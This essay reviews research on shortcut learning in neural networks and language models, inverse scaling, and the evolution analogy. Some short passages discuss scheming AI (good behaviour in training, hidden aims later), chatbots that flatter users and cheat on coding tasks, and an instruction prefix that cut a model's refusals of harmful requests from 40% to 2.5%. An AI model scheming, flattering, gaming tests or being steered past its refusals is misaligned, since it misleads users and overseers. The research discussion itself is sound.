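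Shortcuts therefore have causes other than a preference for large margins. But the proof concerns linear networks and a penalty of unlimited strength, so it doesn't conflict with Puli and colleagues' finding that controlling margins reduced reliance on shortcuts in practice.

### The charge of circularity

Calling a cue "easy" only because a network learned it doesn't explain why the network learned it. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to recognise birds against different backgrounds, and the networks relied on the background more than its reliability justified. The researchers concluded that the background must be more available than the bird. On its own, that reasoning is circular, so it matters that they then made the background less available by removing patches of it or its colour. This test could have failed, but the networks got better at recognising birds on misleading backgrounds.

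The charge does not hold for measures that researchers can determine before the cues compete, though several of these measures require training a network on each cue separately.

| Measure of ease | How to obtain it | How well it predicted the preferred cue |
|---|---|---|
| Straight pieces in the boundary (Shah and colleagues) | From the design of artificial data | Correct in the artificial datasets tested |
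| Recoverability from an untrained network (Hermann and Lampinen) | Train a linear classifier on the untrained network's upper layers | Correct for both pairs of visual cues and for the strings of bits |
| Smallest network that can learn the cue (Scimeca and colleagues) | Train networks of different sizes on each cue | Correct order for four cues |
| Description length after pre-training (Lovering and colleagues) | Train the model on each cue separately | Rank correlations of −0.50 to −0.82 with the counterexamples needed |
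| Match with the largest kernel eigenvalues (*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*) | Compute the kernel and compare it with the cue | Higher for the shortcut in two photograph datasets, but with labels chosen after training |

The last result is the weakest. To find out what the network had learned from real photographs, the researchers inspected its predictions and constructed "shortcut labels" that resembled them. These labels matched the kernel better than the true labels did, but the researchers had chosen them because the network followed them. The measure itself is not circular, since the kernel match can be computed for any labels. The researchers also warn that eigenvalues can mislead when some clusters lie much closer to the origin than others, because a direction may then have a small eigenvalue but a large influence on the trained network.

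All of these studies published the measure and the outcome together. Lovering and colleagues' test is the most convincing, because it covered 20 pairs of cues and five kinds of model, and because its correlations were good but imperfect, as one would expect if nobody had adjusted the measure to fit the results. The differences among the hundred BERT models show that even a perfect ranking would not predict the outcome in every case.

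### Cues that networks learn but do not use

A network may have learned a cue even if it doesn't use it in its answers. Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2022 that retraining only a network's last layer, on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label, is enough to make the network robust to the shortcut. The last layer can only reweight features from earlier layers, so those layers must already have represented the intended cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith similarly found that shape was easy to recover from networks that classified images mostly by texture.

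This doesn't hold for every cue. In their experiment with strings of bits, Hermann and Lampinen could reliably recover the hard cue only from networks that were using it. Shah and colleagues examined only the networks' outputs in their main tests, so their results don't show whether the inner layers had learned anything about vehicles.

The distinction between learning a cue and using it matters for selection reasoning. The usual argument is that a network with a sufficient cue is under no pressure to learn another, but many of the experiments that seem to support it measured only which cue the network used.

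Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, studied both the use of existing features and the effect of training history. They laid artificial textures over CIFAR-10 photographs and varied how often the texture matched the object's category. In one experiment, they kept seven sets of image features fixed, most of them from pre-trained networks, and trained only a simple classifier on top. The classifier recognised 56.9% of objects under a conflicting texture when the texture had carried no information in training, but only 11.4% when it had been a perfect cue. The features were the same in both cases, so the information about the objects was still available in the second, but the classifier made little use of it.

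They also trained whole networks in two stages to test whether a cue's reliability early in training has a lasting effect. The table shows how often networks chose the texture's category when the texture and object conflicted.

| Texture matched the object in the first stage | After the first stage | After 1 pass through second-stage data | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 6.8% | 82.7% | 100% |
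| 25% | 29.0% | 94.1% | 100% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 98.1% | 100% |
| 75% | 74.7% | 99.4% | 100% |

In the first stage, the networks' reliance on texture rose steadily with its reliability, as Park and colleagues had hypothesised. Degrading the photographs did not reduce this reliance if texture remained a perfect cue. In the second stage, texture was highly predictive for all the networks, and most of the benefit of the earlier training disappeared after a single pass. Someone who knew only the first-stage data could have ranked the networks correctly at the end of that stage, but would have badly underestimated how much they relied on texture soon afterwards.

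## Forecasts about shortcuts in large language models

Large language models learn mostly from pre-training, in which they predict the next word across a huge collection of unsorted text. Researchers therefore can't build in the cues and rank them beforehand, as they did with digits and photographs. In 2022 nobody knew whether larger models and more text would weaken or strengthen shortcuts, and two groups of alignment researchers published their expectations.

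### The causal-confusion argument

One group argued that networks trained on fixed datasets would remain "causally confused" however large they became, mistaking correlation for causation. In their example, someone wears shorts and buys ice cream on sunny days, and a model is trained on data about the clothes and the purchases but not the weather. When the person wears shorts, the chance that they buy ice cream is 90% if it is sunny and 25% otherwise.

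Suppose 80% of the days when people wear shorts are sunny in one town, but only 20% are in another. The chance of ice cream on those days is then 77% in the first town and 38% in the second. A model trained on equal numbers of these days from both towns, without town labels, gets the lowest loss by estimating 57.5%, which is wrong for both. More data of the same kind won't change that estimate. The model would also be a poor basis for deciding what to do, because giving people shorts doesn't make them want ice cream.

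As with the pneumonia detectors, no perfect cue is available, so the bare selection claim is enough to predict this result.

The argument from this example is weaker for language models, because text often mentions the variable that is hidden in the example. A story that mentions shorts may well mention the weather. One critic replied that a deep network could infer a hidden common cause from several things that vary together, such as shorts, sunscreen and ice cream. A defender of the argument answered that a model can't identify the right hidden cause unless it has labels for where the data came from or can run experiments.

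Another critic noted that the training text includes a lot of writing about causes, and that people also learn most of their science from books. The critic thought a model could do the same, and that a little training through interaction might supply the rest. As evidence, the critic pointed to a language model's success on mathematical word problems that it had not been fine-tuned on. The defender replied that doing well on one set of problems is different from doing mathematics "robustly", a standard nobody had defined in advance. The two then disagreed about whether a model that used an external calculator would count.

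The group expected that the training data would contain misleading correlations, that pre-training would pick some of them up, and that models would be used in conditions where those correlations failed. They were least sure whether fine-tuning could correct the problem. They gave no model size, date or test. They thought causal confusion was more likely to prevent models from reasoning with human concepts than from becoming highly competent, so the competence of today's models doesn't refute their forecast. One defender added that a system with general human-level intelligence would almost by definition not be causally confused, which makes a counterexample even harder to find.

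Their one example from an existing system was DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. When asked for a green stop sign in a field of red flowers, it drew a red sign in eight out of ten pictures. A commenter answered their argument with a more specific forecast, blaming the way one component had learned to match pictures with captions and expecting a small change in its training to remove the fault.

Another exchange produced a more specific forecast. Someone objected that networks rely on shortcuts even when the training data contain exceptions to them. A defender expected more data and computing power to mostly solve that problem, but not to prevent failures under conditions missing from the training data. Researchers can therefore test separately whether scale reduces reliance on shortcuts that have exceptions in the training data and whether shortcuts without exceptions persist.

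### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The other forecast accompanied the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that ran from June to October 2022 and offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize ($250k Prize Pool)* applied selection reasoning to scale, arguing that if the training objective or the data are flawed, training will push models towards flawed behaviour, and push larger models further.

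The announcement also contained a more specific idea, which the organisers labelled speculative. People often put a few solved examples in a prompt before the real question. If those examples happen to share a misleading pattern, larger models might do worse because they are better at noticing it.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes but no second or grand prizes. Entrants had to show results on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the tasks on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which guarded against tasks that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3.

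One winning task, Hindsight Neglect, closely matches the speculative example. The prompt gives ten correctly solved examples, each describing a bet and whether it was the right decision, and then asks about one more. In all ten examples, people who made a good bet won money and people who made a bad one lost it, so a model can explain every answer by the outcome alone. In the final question, David takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of gaining 5, and he wins. The bet was a mistake because it loses 46.70 dollars on average, but a model that judges by the outcome would call it the right decision.

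The examples in the prompt work like a tiny training set in which two cues both predict the answer perfectly, although the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. The smallest models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy fell below that once training reached around 10²² arithmetic operations, apparently because the models had become able to follow the misleading pattern.

The organisers made this prediction in advance, publishing both the mechanism and the direction of the effect before the contest began. But entrants could try many tasks on GPT-3 and submit only those that showed the effect, and the announcement may have given someone the idea for this task. The result shows that such tasks exist and that the effect carries over to other models, but it gives little indication of how common the effect is.

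McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by four suggested causes. In some tasks, a model has to override text it has memorised, for example by ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" because the prompt asks for that word. In another, training on human writing may cause a model to repeat human errors of logic. Two tasks have misleading examples in the prompt, and four contain a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one. In one of these, a model must complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". A model that associates beagles with dogs but ignores the "not" will choose "dog".

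Distractor tasks suggest three stages as models grow. A small model can do neither the real task nor the easier distractor, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can do only the distractor, so it gives wrong answers consistently. A large enough model does the real task. Accuracy on two-option questions would then start near 50%, fall towards zero and rise towards 100%.

### Trends that reversed

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 winning tasks. The largest model had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much computation in training as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance followed a U shape on six tasks, falling and then rising, while it improved throughout on one and kept getting worse on only four.

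| Suggested cause | Tasks | Still worse with size | U-shaped | Better with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Imitated human errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Distractor task | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Misleading examples | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The term "U-shaped" can overstate the recovery. McKenzie and colleagues point out that in three of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM still did worse than small ones. Wei and colleagues had only four model sizes, so each curve has only four points.

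Changing the prompt also helped. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, the four remaining trends became U-shaped or flat. Examples that also included the reasoning raised accuracy on the logic task to nearly 100% at every model size. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then reached 100% with OpenAI's GPT-4. But GPT-4 scored below chance on the task with altered quotations.

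Wei and colleagues offered the distractor explanation as a speculative account of reversals they had already seen. It doesn't specify how large a model must be to reach each stage, so it is consistent with performance that falls, rises, or does one and then the other. It is also consistent with the two distractor tasks on which performance kept getting worse, since PaLM may have been too small. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to predict the scale at which a trend will reverse.

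Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, make a similar complaint about claims that larger models gain new abilities. They argue that one can test whether error falls with computation along a particular curve, but not whether new abilities will unexpectedly emerge, because that claim leaves open which abilities will emerge and when.

One commenter on *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the organisers' post about the second-round winners, asked why the logic task wasn't strong evidence against the view that language models are an early form of dangerous general intelligence. The commenter guessed that people who held this view would just predict a U-shape, with performance falling and then recovering as models grew. That prediction would have been right for this task, since GPT-4 was nearly perfect on it. But unless it specified the model size at which performance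 would recover, no number of failures could have refuted it.

### Old shortcuts in newer models

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models on six shortcuts. Their Shortcut Suite combines ordinary MNLI pairs, pairs that test the three HANS heuristics about shared words, and MNLI pairs altered in ways that should not affect the answer. One alteration adds an irrelevant negation such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis. Another repeats a phrase like "red is red" five times, and a third rewrites the premise in biblical English.

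With instructions alone, GPT-4 scored 85.6% on ordinary pairs and 100% on pairs with misleading lexical overlap, where BERT had scored 16%. It scored 73.5% on misleading subsequences and 80.0% on misleading constituents. The added negations reduced its accuracy to 54.3%. Some of that loss may come from the strangeness of the sentences, because the repeated phrases also reduced accuracy, to 67.4%. But GPT-4 also answered "contradiction" more often after the negations, which would be expected if it still associated negation with that label.

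Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless the prompt asks them to reason step by step. They base this mainly on three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2. The last three columns give accuracy on pairs where the heuristic misleads.

| Prompt | Parameters | Ordinary pairs | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 7 billion | 42.1% | 40.0% | 46.4% | 25.4% |
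| | 13 billion | 54.3% | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| | 70 billion | 57.7% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| Three examples | 7 billion | 40.2% | 75.3% | 59.5% | 33.1% |
| | 13 billion | 59.1% | 48.5% | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| | 70 billion | 57.8% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Three examples with reasoning | 7 billion | 43.8% | 34.9% | 37.7% | 42.1% |
| | 13 billion | 60.6% | 51.1% | 37.2% | 32.6% |
| | 70 billion | 70.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% | 38.4% |

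The conclusion holds for prompts with three plain examples, where the largest model answered "entailment" to almost every HANS pair. It doesn't hold for instructions alone, where the middle model did worst on two of the three heuristics and the largest did at least as well as the smallest on all of them. The smallest model's better scores with three examples don't show much understanding, because it got only 40.2% of ordinary pairs right, compared with 33% for guessing.

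The same 70-billion-parameter model scored 3.6% or 66.2% on misleading overlap, depending on whether the examples in the prompt included reasoning. Any forecast about how scale affects this shortcut would therefore have had to specify the prompt. The 2023 study of in-context learning also found that step-by-step reasoning is not a dependable remedy.

### Sentence patterns

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that language models associate subject areas with particular sequences of parts of speech, a shortcut that neither of the 2022 forecasts included. A model that correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same sequence.

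The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 statements of fact. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work, had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on the same facts written in the patterns used for other kinds of fact.

| Parameters | Usual pattern | Another kind's pattern | Usual pattern, key words replaced by antonyms | Usual pattern, random words |
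|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 90% | 24% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% | 13% |

Accuracy on paraphrases of the usual statement rose with model size, from 53% to 84%, but the larger models lost about as much accuracy as the smallest when the pattern came from another kind of fact. The pattern alone wasn't enough, since random words in the usual pattern produced few correct answers.

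The shortcut was more reasonable than the experiment's design makes it look. To remove other clues, Shaib and colleagues worded every statement in neutral terms such as "X is associated with Y". A person's name could go with a birthplace, an occupation or a religion, and in training often only the pattern indicated which one to supply. The bare selection claim therefore implies that the models would use the pattern. Also, "France" may not be the only right answer when a neutral statement about Paris follows the pattern used for genres.

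Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not fine-tuned themselves, though not in reasoning models. When they reworded instructions for judging the sentiment of short messages, OLMo 2's accuracy was 85% with familiar patterns and 48% with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both. But they classed a pattern as familiar for a given item if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it had not. A reworded version of an instruction that has already failed will tend to fail again, whatever the cause, so this gap is weak evidence of a shortcut. They call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm what those models were trained on.

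In one test of safety training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. It refused only 2.5% when the researchers put an instruction from a set of reasoning exercises before each request, but 48% when the instruction came from mathematics exercises. The reasoning exercises contained no refusals, so the model may have learned to associate their sentence pattern with compliance. The meaning of the added instruction could also have distracted the model.

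### Faded, persistent and new

The record so far is mixed. OpenAI's best model stopped failing Hindsight Neglect in 2023, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the task as the standard example of inverse scaling. Simple lexical overlap no longer misled GPT-4 when it was given only instructions, but it still misled Llama and Qwen models that researchers fine-tuned on MNLI in 2026. Models also still answer many questions about images without the image.

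*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents a newer form of failure, in which models become less accurate on some tasks when they use more computation to reason before answering. It started from the 2022 contest's finding that extra capacity can go into misleading heuristics, so the earlier work helped researchers decide where to look for failures.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger open models did worse than smaller ones on 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark it examined. These percentages suggest that getting worse with size is the exception on ordinary benchmarks, but they don't measure shortcuts, because a larger model can fail a problem for other reasons.

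### Whether improvement is also what selection predicts

In 2022, a forecaster could have used selection reasoning to argue that larger models would rely on shortcuts more, or that they would rely on them less. Training rewards a model for using every regularity in the text, and larger models can detect more of them. But training also penalises a model each time a shortcut fails, and larger models are better able to learn what the exceptions have in common. Both arguments start from the same loss function, so to choose between them, a forecaster needs to know how often each shortcut fails in the training data and how large a model must be to learn the alternative.

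A defender of selection reasoning can reply that broad pre-training changes the pressure. In MNLI, a premise nearly always entails a hypothesis made up of its words. In books, arguments and conversations, the same words in a different order often mean something else, so a model that ignored the order would predict the next word badly. On this view, more varied data should bring improvement, and the people who predicted persistent shortcuts misjudged the data.

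This reply is reasonable, and some evidence supports it. Tu and colleagues found that most pre-trained models needed the exceptions in MNLI to do well on HANS. The sentence-pattern experiment also fits, because each kind of fact had only one pattern, so nothing in the fine-tuning data could correct the larger models. The defender of the causal-confusion argument expected scale to help where there are exceptions, and both results are consistent with this.

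But varied data don't always help, as the example of the two towns shows. Variety corrects a shortcut only if the model's input contains something that distinguishes the cases where the shortcut works from those where it fails. The input includes the grammar of the sentence, which distinguishes these cases for shared words, but it may not include the weather, which distinguishes them for shorts and ice cream.

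The reply could become an advance prediction if someone counted the exceptions to a shortcut in the pre-training text, checked whether the text also contained the information needed to explain them, and then named the shortcuts that a larger model would stop using. McCoy and colleagues counted such exceptions in MNLI, but the 2022 forecasts included no such counts.

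## Whether the comparison with natural selection holds

People who forecast what training will produce often compare it with natural selection, which also keeps whatever works without anyone intending the result. Alignment writers disagree about how much one can infer from the comparison. Biologists and philosophers had a similar dispute about inferences from natural selection itself, and in some cases biologists used natural selection to make exact predictions.

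### Rules that fit the same data

One critic of selection arguments thought many arguments about AI go from "training rewards this" to "the network will do this" without considering how training changes a network. To illustrate the gap, the critic imagined a gunsmith who understands natural selection but has seen few animals. The gunsmith expects wolves to evolve sniper rifles, because a wolf with a rifle would have a huge advantage over other wolves. He is right about the advantage, but no series of mutations leads from an ordinary wolf to an armed one, and he could find this out only by learning some biology.

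The critic also objected that training rewards many rules equally. If people press a button whenever they like an AI's joke, training favours a system that seeks approval. But it equally favours a system that will seek approval until next year and something else afterwards, since both get the same feedback today. Most people would dismiss the second system as needlessly complicated, probably rightly, but they would be relying on inductive bias rather than selection.

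Reward also can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. A program that learns a strategy game by trial and error won't learn to use a glitch worth a million points if it never stumbles on the 300 exact moves that trigger it. This matters less for image classifiers, because the network is exposed to the cues in every training photograph whether or not it uses them.

A defender replied that networks trained to score highly in a video game also tend to score well from new starting positions, so they must have learned something that correlates with the reward. The critic agreed, but thought this was too weak to show which correlate a network would learn, which is what someone predicting shortcuts needs to know.

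The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the same problem for natural selection. Black dots in a frog's surroundings are usually flies, so a frog that snaps at dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies. Fodor thought selection could not determine which of the two a frog aims at, and he considered this an objection to Darwinism. Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that frogs have no inner goal that precise. An experimenter can study a frog's shortcuts without settling that question by moving a black pellet past the frog, just as one can test an image classifier with a photograph of a cow on sand.

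Belrose and Pope mainly criticise the argument that training will probably produce an AI that schemes, meaning one that behaves well in training in order to pursue hidden aims later. The argument rests on the claim that many more possible aims would lead an AI to scheme than to be honest. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that training nearly always produces a network that overfits, because many more functions memorise the training data than generalise from them.

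They calculate this for adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. About 10^430,096,561 of these fit a training set of 992 problems, and nearly all of those give wrong answers to most new problems. Yet networks trained on those 992 problems do generalise to new ones. Networks can also learn bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit the training data but fail on new data. These networks scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%, while ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%.

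The parody refutes the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any rule that fits, but not the bare selection claim, which doesn't include that assumption. It also has little bearing on shortcuts, which are a different failure from overfitting.

Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay replied that a proper count gives simpler rules more weight, partly because more parameter settings produce them, and that this weighted count correctly predicts generalisation. A sceptic asked what the counting then adds. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, its bias is probably close to 0.6, even though most possible values are not.

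The sceptic's example from AI was a case of shortcut learning. Langosco and colleagues had trained a network to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to run right, and ignored the coin when it lay elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training levels mostly corrected this. Countless strange rules would also have fitted the new levels, but the network learned to go for the coin. A defender answered that, on any reasonable weighting, unwanted rules still outweigh wanted ones. The sceptic asked why, if that were so, speech synthesis and image classification work. To resolve this, someone would have to specify the weights, which would amount to giving a theory of inductive bias.

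### What the analogy predicts about training

Another critic asked whether the comparison with evolution had ever predicted anything about deep learning besides catastrophe. The comparison doesn't help anyone choose between two common versions of gradient descent, for example. The critic also knew of no technique that it had inspired, while the brain had inspired several, including convolutional networks.

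Defenders of the comparison listed several parallels. Networks overfit their training data, and species adapt so closely to one habitat that they do badly in others. A network trained on a new task often loses skills from the old one, much as cave animals lose their eyes. Tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, and small amounts of the right chemical can poison almost any organism. Learning rates, like mutation rates, work best at intermediate values.

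The critic replied that people had fitted these parallels to facts already known, and that some fit badly. Engineers usually get the best results by lowering the learning rate during training, and the critic knew of nothing similar in evolution. A defender suggested that someone clever could have predicted this, because more complex organisms generally have lower mutation rates and networks grow more complex during training. This explanation was also fitted to a known result, but the defender then asked whether a falling rate still works best when a network's complexity stays the same, which could test it.

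Other defenders pointed to a mathematical connection. If the members of a population differ slightly and at random from the average, selection moves the average in the direction that raises fitness, by roughly the variance in the population times the slope of the logarithm of fitness. This resembles a step of gradient descent, with the variance in place of the learning rate. But the resemblance holds only for small steps, and the slope depends on what mutations or parameters do. A single mutation can change how a brain grows and so affect millions of later processing steps, whereas a standard network must compute its answer in a fixed and fairly small number of layers. What counts as simple may therefore differ greatly between evolution and network training.

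Training also differs from natural selection in more basic ways. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich use the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals in a population must vary, the variants must differ in survival and reproduction, and offspring must inherit the differences. When an engineer trains one network, there is no population and nothing reproduces. Gradient descent calculates which change would help, whereas evolution tries random changes and keeps some of them.

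Boudry and Friederich discuss the wider development of AI, in which companies copy and modify successful systems. They accept that this process may meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that evolution can be Darwinian to a greater or lesser degree. Designers make large deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competitors, which makes the process less like evolution in the wild. They compare it to domestication, where breeders can select for docility. We can't predict which traits will spread just from knowing that selection is taking place.

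Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise the most prominent use of the analogy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a recent book that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would enjoy ice cream, and that the preferences of a powerful AI will be just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues object that a theory with implications only for future superintelligent systems can't be tested today. The book's online appendix lists present-day evidence of "alien drives", including chatbots that flatter users and cheat on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do these things too, so the evidence fits "human drives" better. Neither side had specified beforehand which behaviour would count as alien, so the list gives little support to either theory.

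They also argue that evolution is the wrong comparison. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. They think gradient descent is closer to learning in the brain. They give the example of a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest, who will probably come to condemn it too, and conclude that "you do get what you train for".

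Shortcuts make that slogan harder to apply. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, it also learned to use signs of which hospital each X-ray came from. The slogan fits this case only if "what one trains for" includes every regularity in the data.

One commenter defended Yudkowsky and Soares by saying that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so its absence today proves little. That may be true, but the same reasoning would make the shortcuts that present-day systems learn at most weak evidence for the theory.

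### The charge that natural selection was a tautology

Critics have called the theory of natural selection unfalsifiable too. If "the fittest" means the organisms that leave the most offspring, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true by definition. The easy-cue claim is also true by definition if "easy" means whatever the network learned.

In his 1974 autobiography, the philosopher Karl Popper called Darwinism a "metaphysical research programme" rather than a testable theory, though he thought it very valuable. He withdrew this in a 1977 lecture at Darwin College, Cambridge, saying that natural selection could be formulated so that it was far from tautological. He added that in this form it was not universally true, since not everything that evolves is useful. The easy-cue claim likewise became testable once researchers measured ease separately, and it turned out to be usually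 but not always true.

Susan Mills and John Beatty offered a general answer in 1979 by defining fitness as a propensity, the number of offspring an organism can be expected to leave given its traits and environment. Suppose lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other has children. On the circular definition the survivor was fitter, but on theirs the twins were equally fit and one was unlucky. They compared fitness to solubility, which salt has because of its structure, even if nobody has put it in water.

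This answer requires researchers to estimate the propensity from something other than the outcome. It also means that one counterexample can't refute a prediction. For example, a single BERT model that gets most subject-object swaps right doesn't refute the claim that training on MNLI tends to produce word-matching models, so researchers need many runs to test it.

Stephen Jay Gould and Lewontin made a different complaint, also in 1979. They granted that claims about natural selection could be tested, but accused many biologists of not testing them. In their account, these biologists divided an animal into traits, invented a use for each one, and stopped once they had a plausible story. If the story failed, they invented another. Gould and Lewontin listed other possible explanations, including that a trait had spread by chance or was a by-product of another trait.

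One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was a study of bluebirds by David Barash. He placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the stuffed bird, and to some extent their own mates, much more the first time. Barash explained this as a defence against raising another male's young, since attacks are useful only while the female can still be fertilised. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might just have got used to the stuffed bird. Barash could have checked by showing it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid. When other researchers ran a similar experiment on a related species, they found no such defence.

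Like Barash's story, the suggestion that image classifiers learn texture because texture is sufficient sounded plausible whether or not the classifiers relied on texture. As with the bluebirds, experiments that changed one thing at a time were more informative.

### Predicting the share of sons

William Hamilton's work on sex ratios shows how exact an argument from selection can be. In a large population where any male can mate with any female, selection usually favours equal investment in sons and daughters. If sons are rare, each son has more mates on average, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren, and the shortage disappears.

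In 1967 Hamilton considered animals that mate where they hatch. Suppose n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in one place, their offspring mate there, and only the daughters then leave. A mother's extra sons are partly wasted because her sons compete with each other for the same mates, while extra daughters are not wasted and give her sons more mates.

In a simple example, two mothers have 100 offspring each, and a mother's success is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons fertilise. If both produce 25 sons, each mother has 75 daughters and her sons fertilise half of the 150 females, so her total is 150. If one mother switches to 50 sons, she has 50 daughters and her sons fertilise two thirds of the 125 females, so her total is 133. If she switches to 10 sons instead, her total is 137. Both changes lower her success, so selection should keep the share of sons at 25%.

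For the general case, let one mother produce a share x of sons while the others produce r. For each egg she lays, her success is

(1 − x) + x · [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − r)] / [x + (n − 1)r].

At the stable share, a small change in x from r makes no difference, so setting the derivative with respect to x to zero at x = r gives r = (n − 1)/2n. In wasps, sons develop from unfertilised eggs, so inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters than to her sons. Later theorists corrected the formula to account for this, giving (n − 1)(2n − 1)/[n(4n − 1)].

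| Mothers | Predicted share of sons | With the correction for wasps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, or just enough sons to fertilise the daughters | The same |
| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 5 | 40% | 38% |
| 10 | 45% | 44% |

Hamilton already knew of many insects and mites that mate with their siblings and produce few males, so his theory accommodated that fact. It also made a riskier prediction, that the share of sons would rise with the number of mothers. John Werren tested this in the early 1980s on *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs in the pupae of flies. The share of sons rose with the number of mothers, roughly as predicted. Edward Allen Herre found the same in Panamanian fig wasps, whose mothers die inside the fig, where a researcher can count them.

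Werren also tested the case in which a second wasp finds a pupa that already contains eggs. Suppose the first wasp has laid 91 daughters and 9 sons. By the same calculation as above, a second wasp with only 10 eggs should lay only sons, because they will find plenty of unrelated mates. With 100 eggs, she should lay about 21 sons. Werren found that second wasps did produce a smaller share of sons when they laid more eggs relative to the first wasp, which a vague idea that wasps economise on sons would not have implied.

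The gunsmith could not have derived any of these numbers. The formula requires that mating happens before the daughters leave, that the sons stay, and that the mothers are unrelated and lay similar numbers of eggs. Wasps must also be able to choose the sex of an egg, by fertilising it or not, and to tell whether other females are present. Selection supplies one step of the argument, that a sex ratio is stable when no mother gains by departing from it.

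Wasps of the genus *Melittobia* seemed to contradict the theory, because in laboratory experiments only a few per cent of their offspring were sons, however many mothers shared a host. In 2021 Abe and colleagues proposed that mothers that stay where they hatched usually lay beside close relatives, so their sons still compete with kin. This explanation came after the anomaly, but it implied that mothers that had flown in from elsewhere should adjust their share of sons, and the team found that they did.

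### A game between training examples

Li and colleagues tried to make an evolutionary argument about shortcuts similarly definite. Their model also describes training dynamics, but it takes its equations from evolutionary game theory, which studies how more successful strategies spread through a population. The players are the training examples. Each example pushes the network's parameters towards either the intended cue or the shortcut, and its payoff is how much its own loss falls after an update.

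The payoffs depend on how much training each cue's subnetwork has already had and on γ, which measures how much training one cue affects examples that use the other. The table shows the payoffs when γ is 0.2 and earlier training is 0.1 for the intended cue and 0.2 for the shortcut.

| | Update serves the intended cue | Update serves the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Example that uses the intended cue | 0.94 | −0.19 |
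| Example that uses the shortcut | 0.16 | 0.78 |

In full-batch training, every update averages over all the examples. Examples that use the intended cue then do better than those that use the shortcut only if they make up more than about 55% of the total, and below that share the shortcut spreads. Li and colleagues also let each example switch at random with a small probability, like a mutation. With 1,000 examples, 553 would have to switch at once to escape a state in which all use the shortcut, but only 448 to escape one in which all use the intended cue. In the very long run, the network therefore relies on the shortcut nearly all the time.

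Small batches change this. If a few examples use the intended cue and happen to fill a batch, the update is based on them alone. They then receive 0.94, compared with 0.78 in batches made up entirely of shortcut examples, so use of the intended cue can spread even if it is rare at first. Li and colleagues prove that the intended cue prevails in the long run, provided there are enough examples and the shortcut has already had enough training.

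The prediction is definite, but much of it comes from the assumptions. Li and colleagues assume, rather than derive from gradient descent, that strategies with higher payoffs spread. They also assume that serving the shortcut harms examples that use the intended cue, while serving the intended cue helps examples that use the shortcut. This asymmetry tilts full-batch training towards the shortcut. If γ were zero and both cues had had equal training, the threshold would be exactly half.

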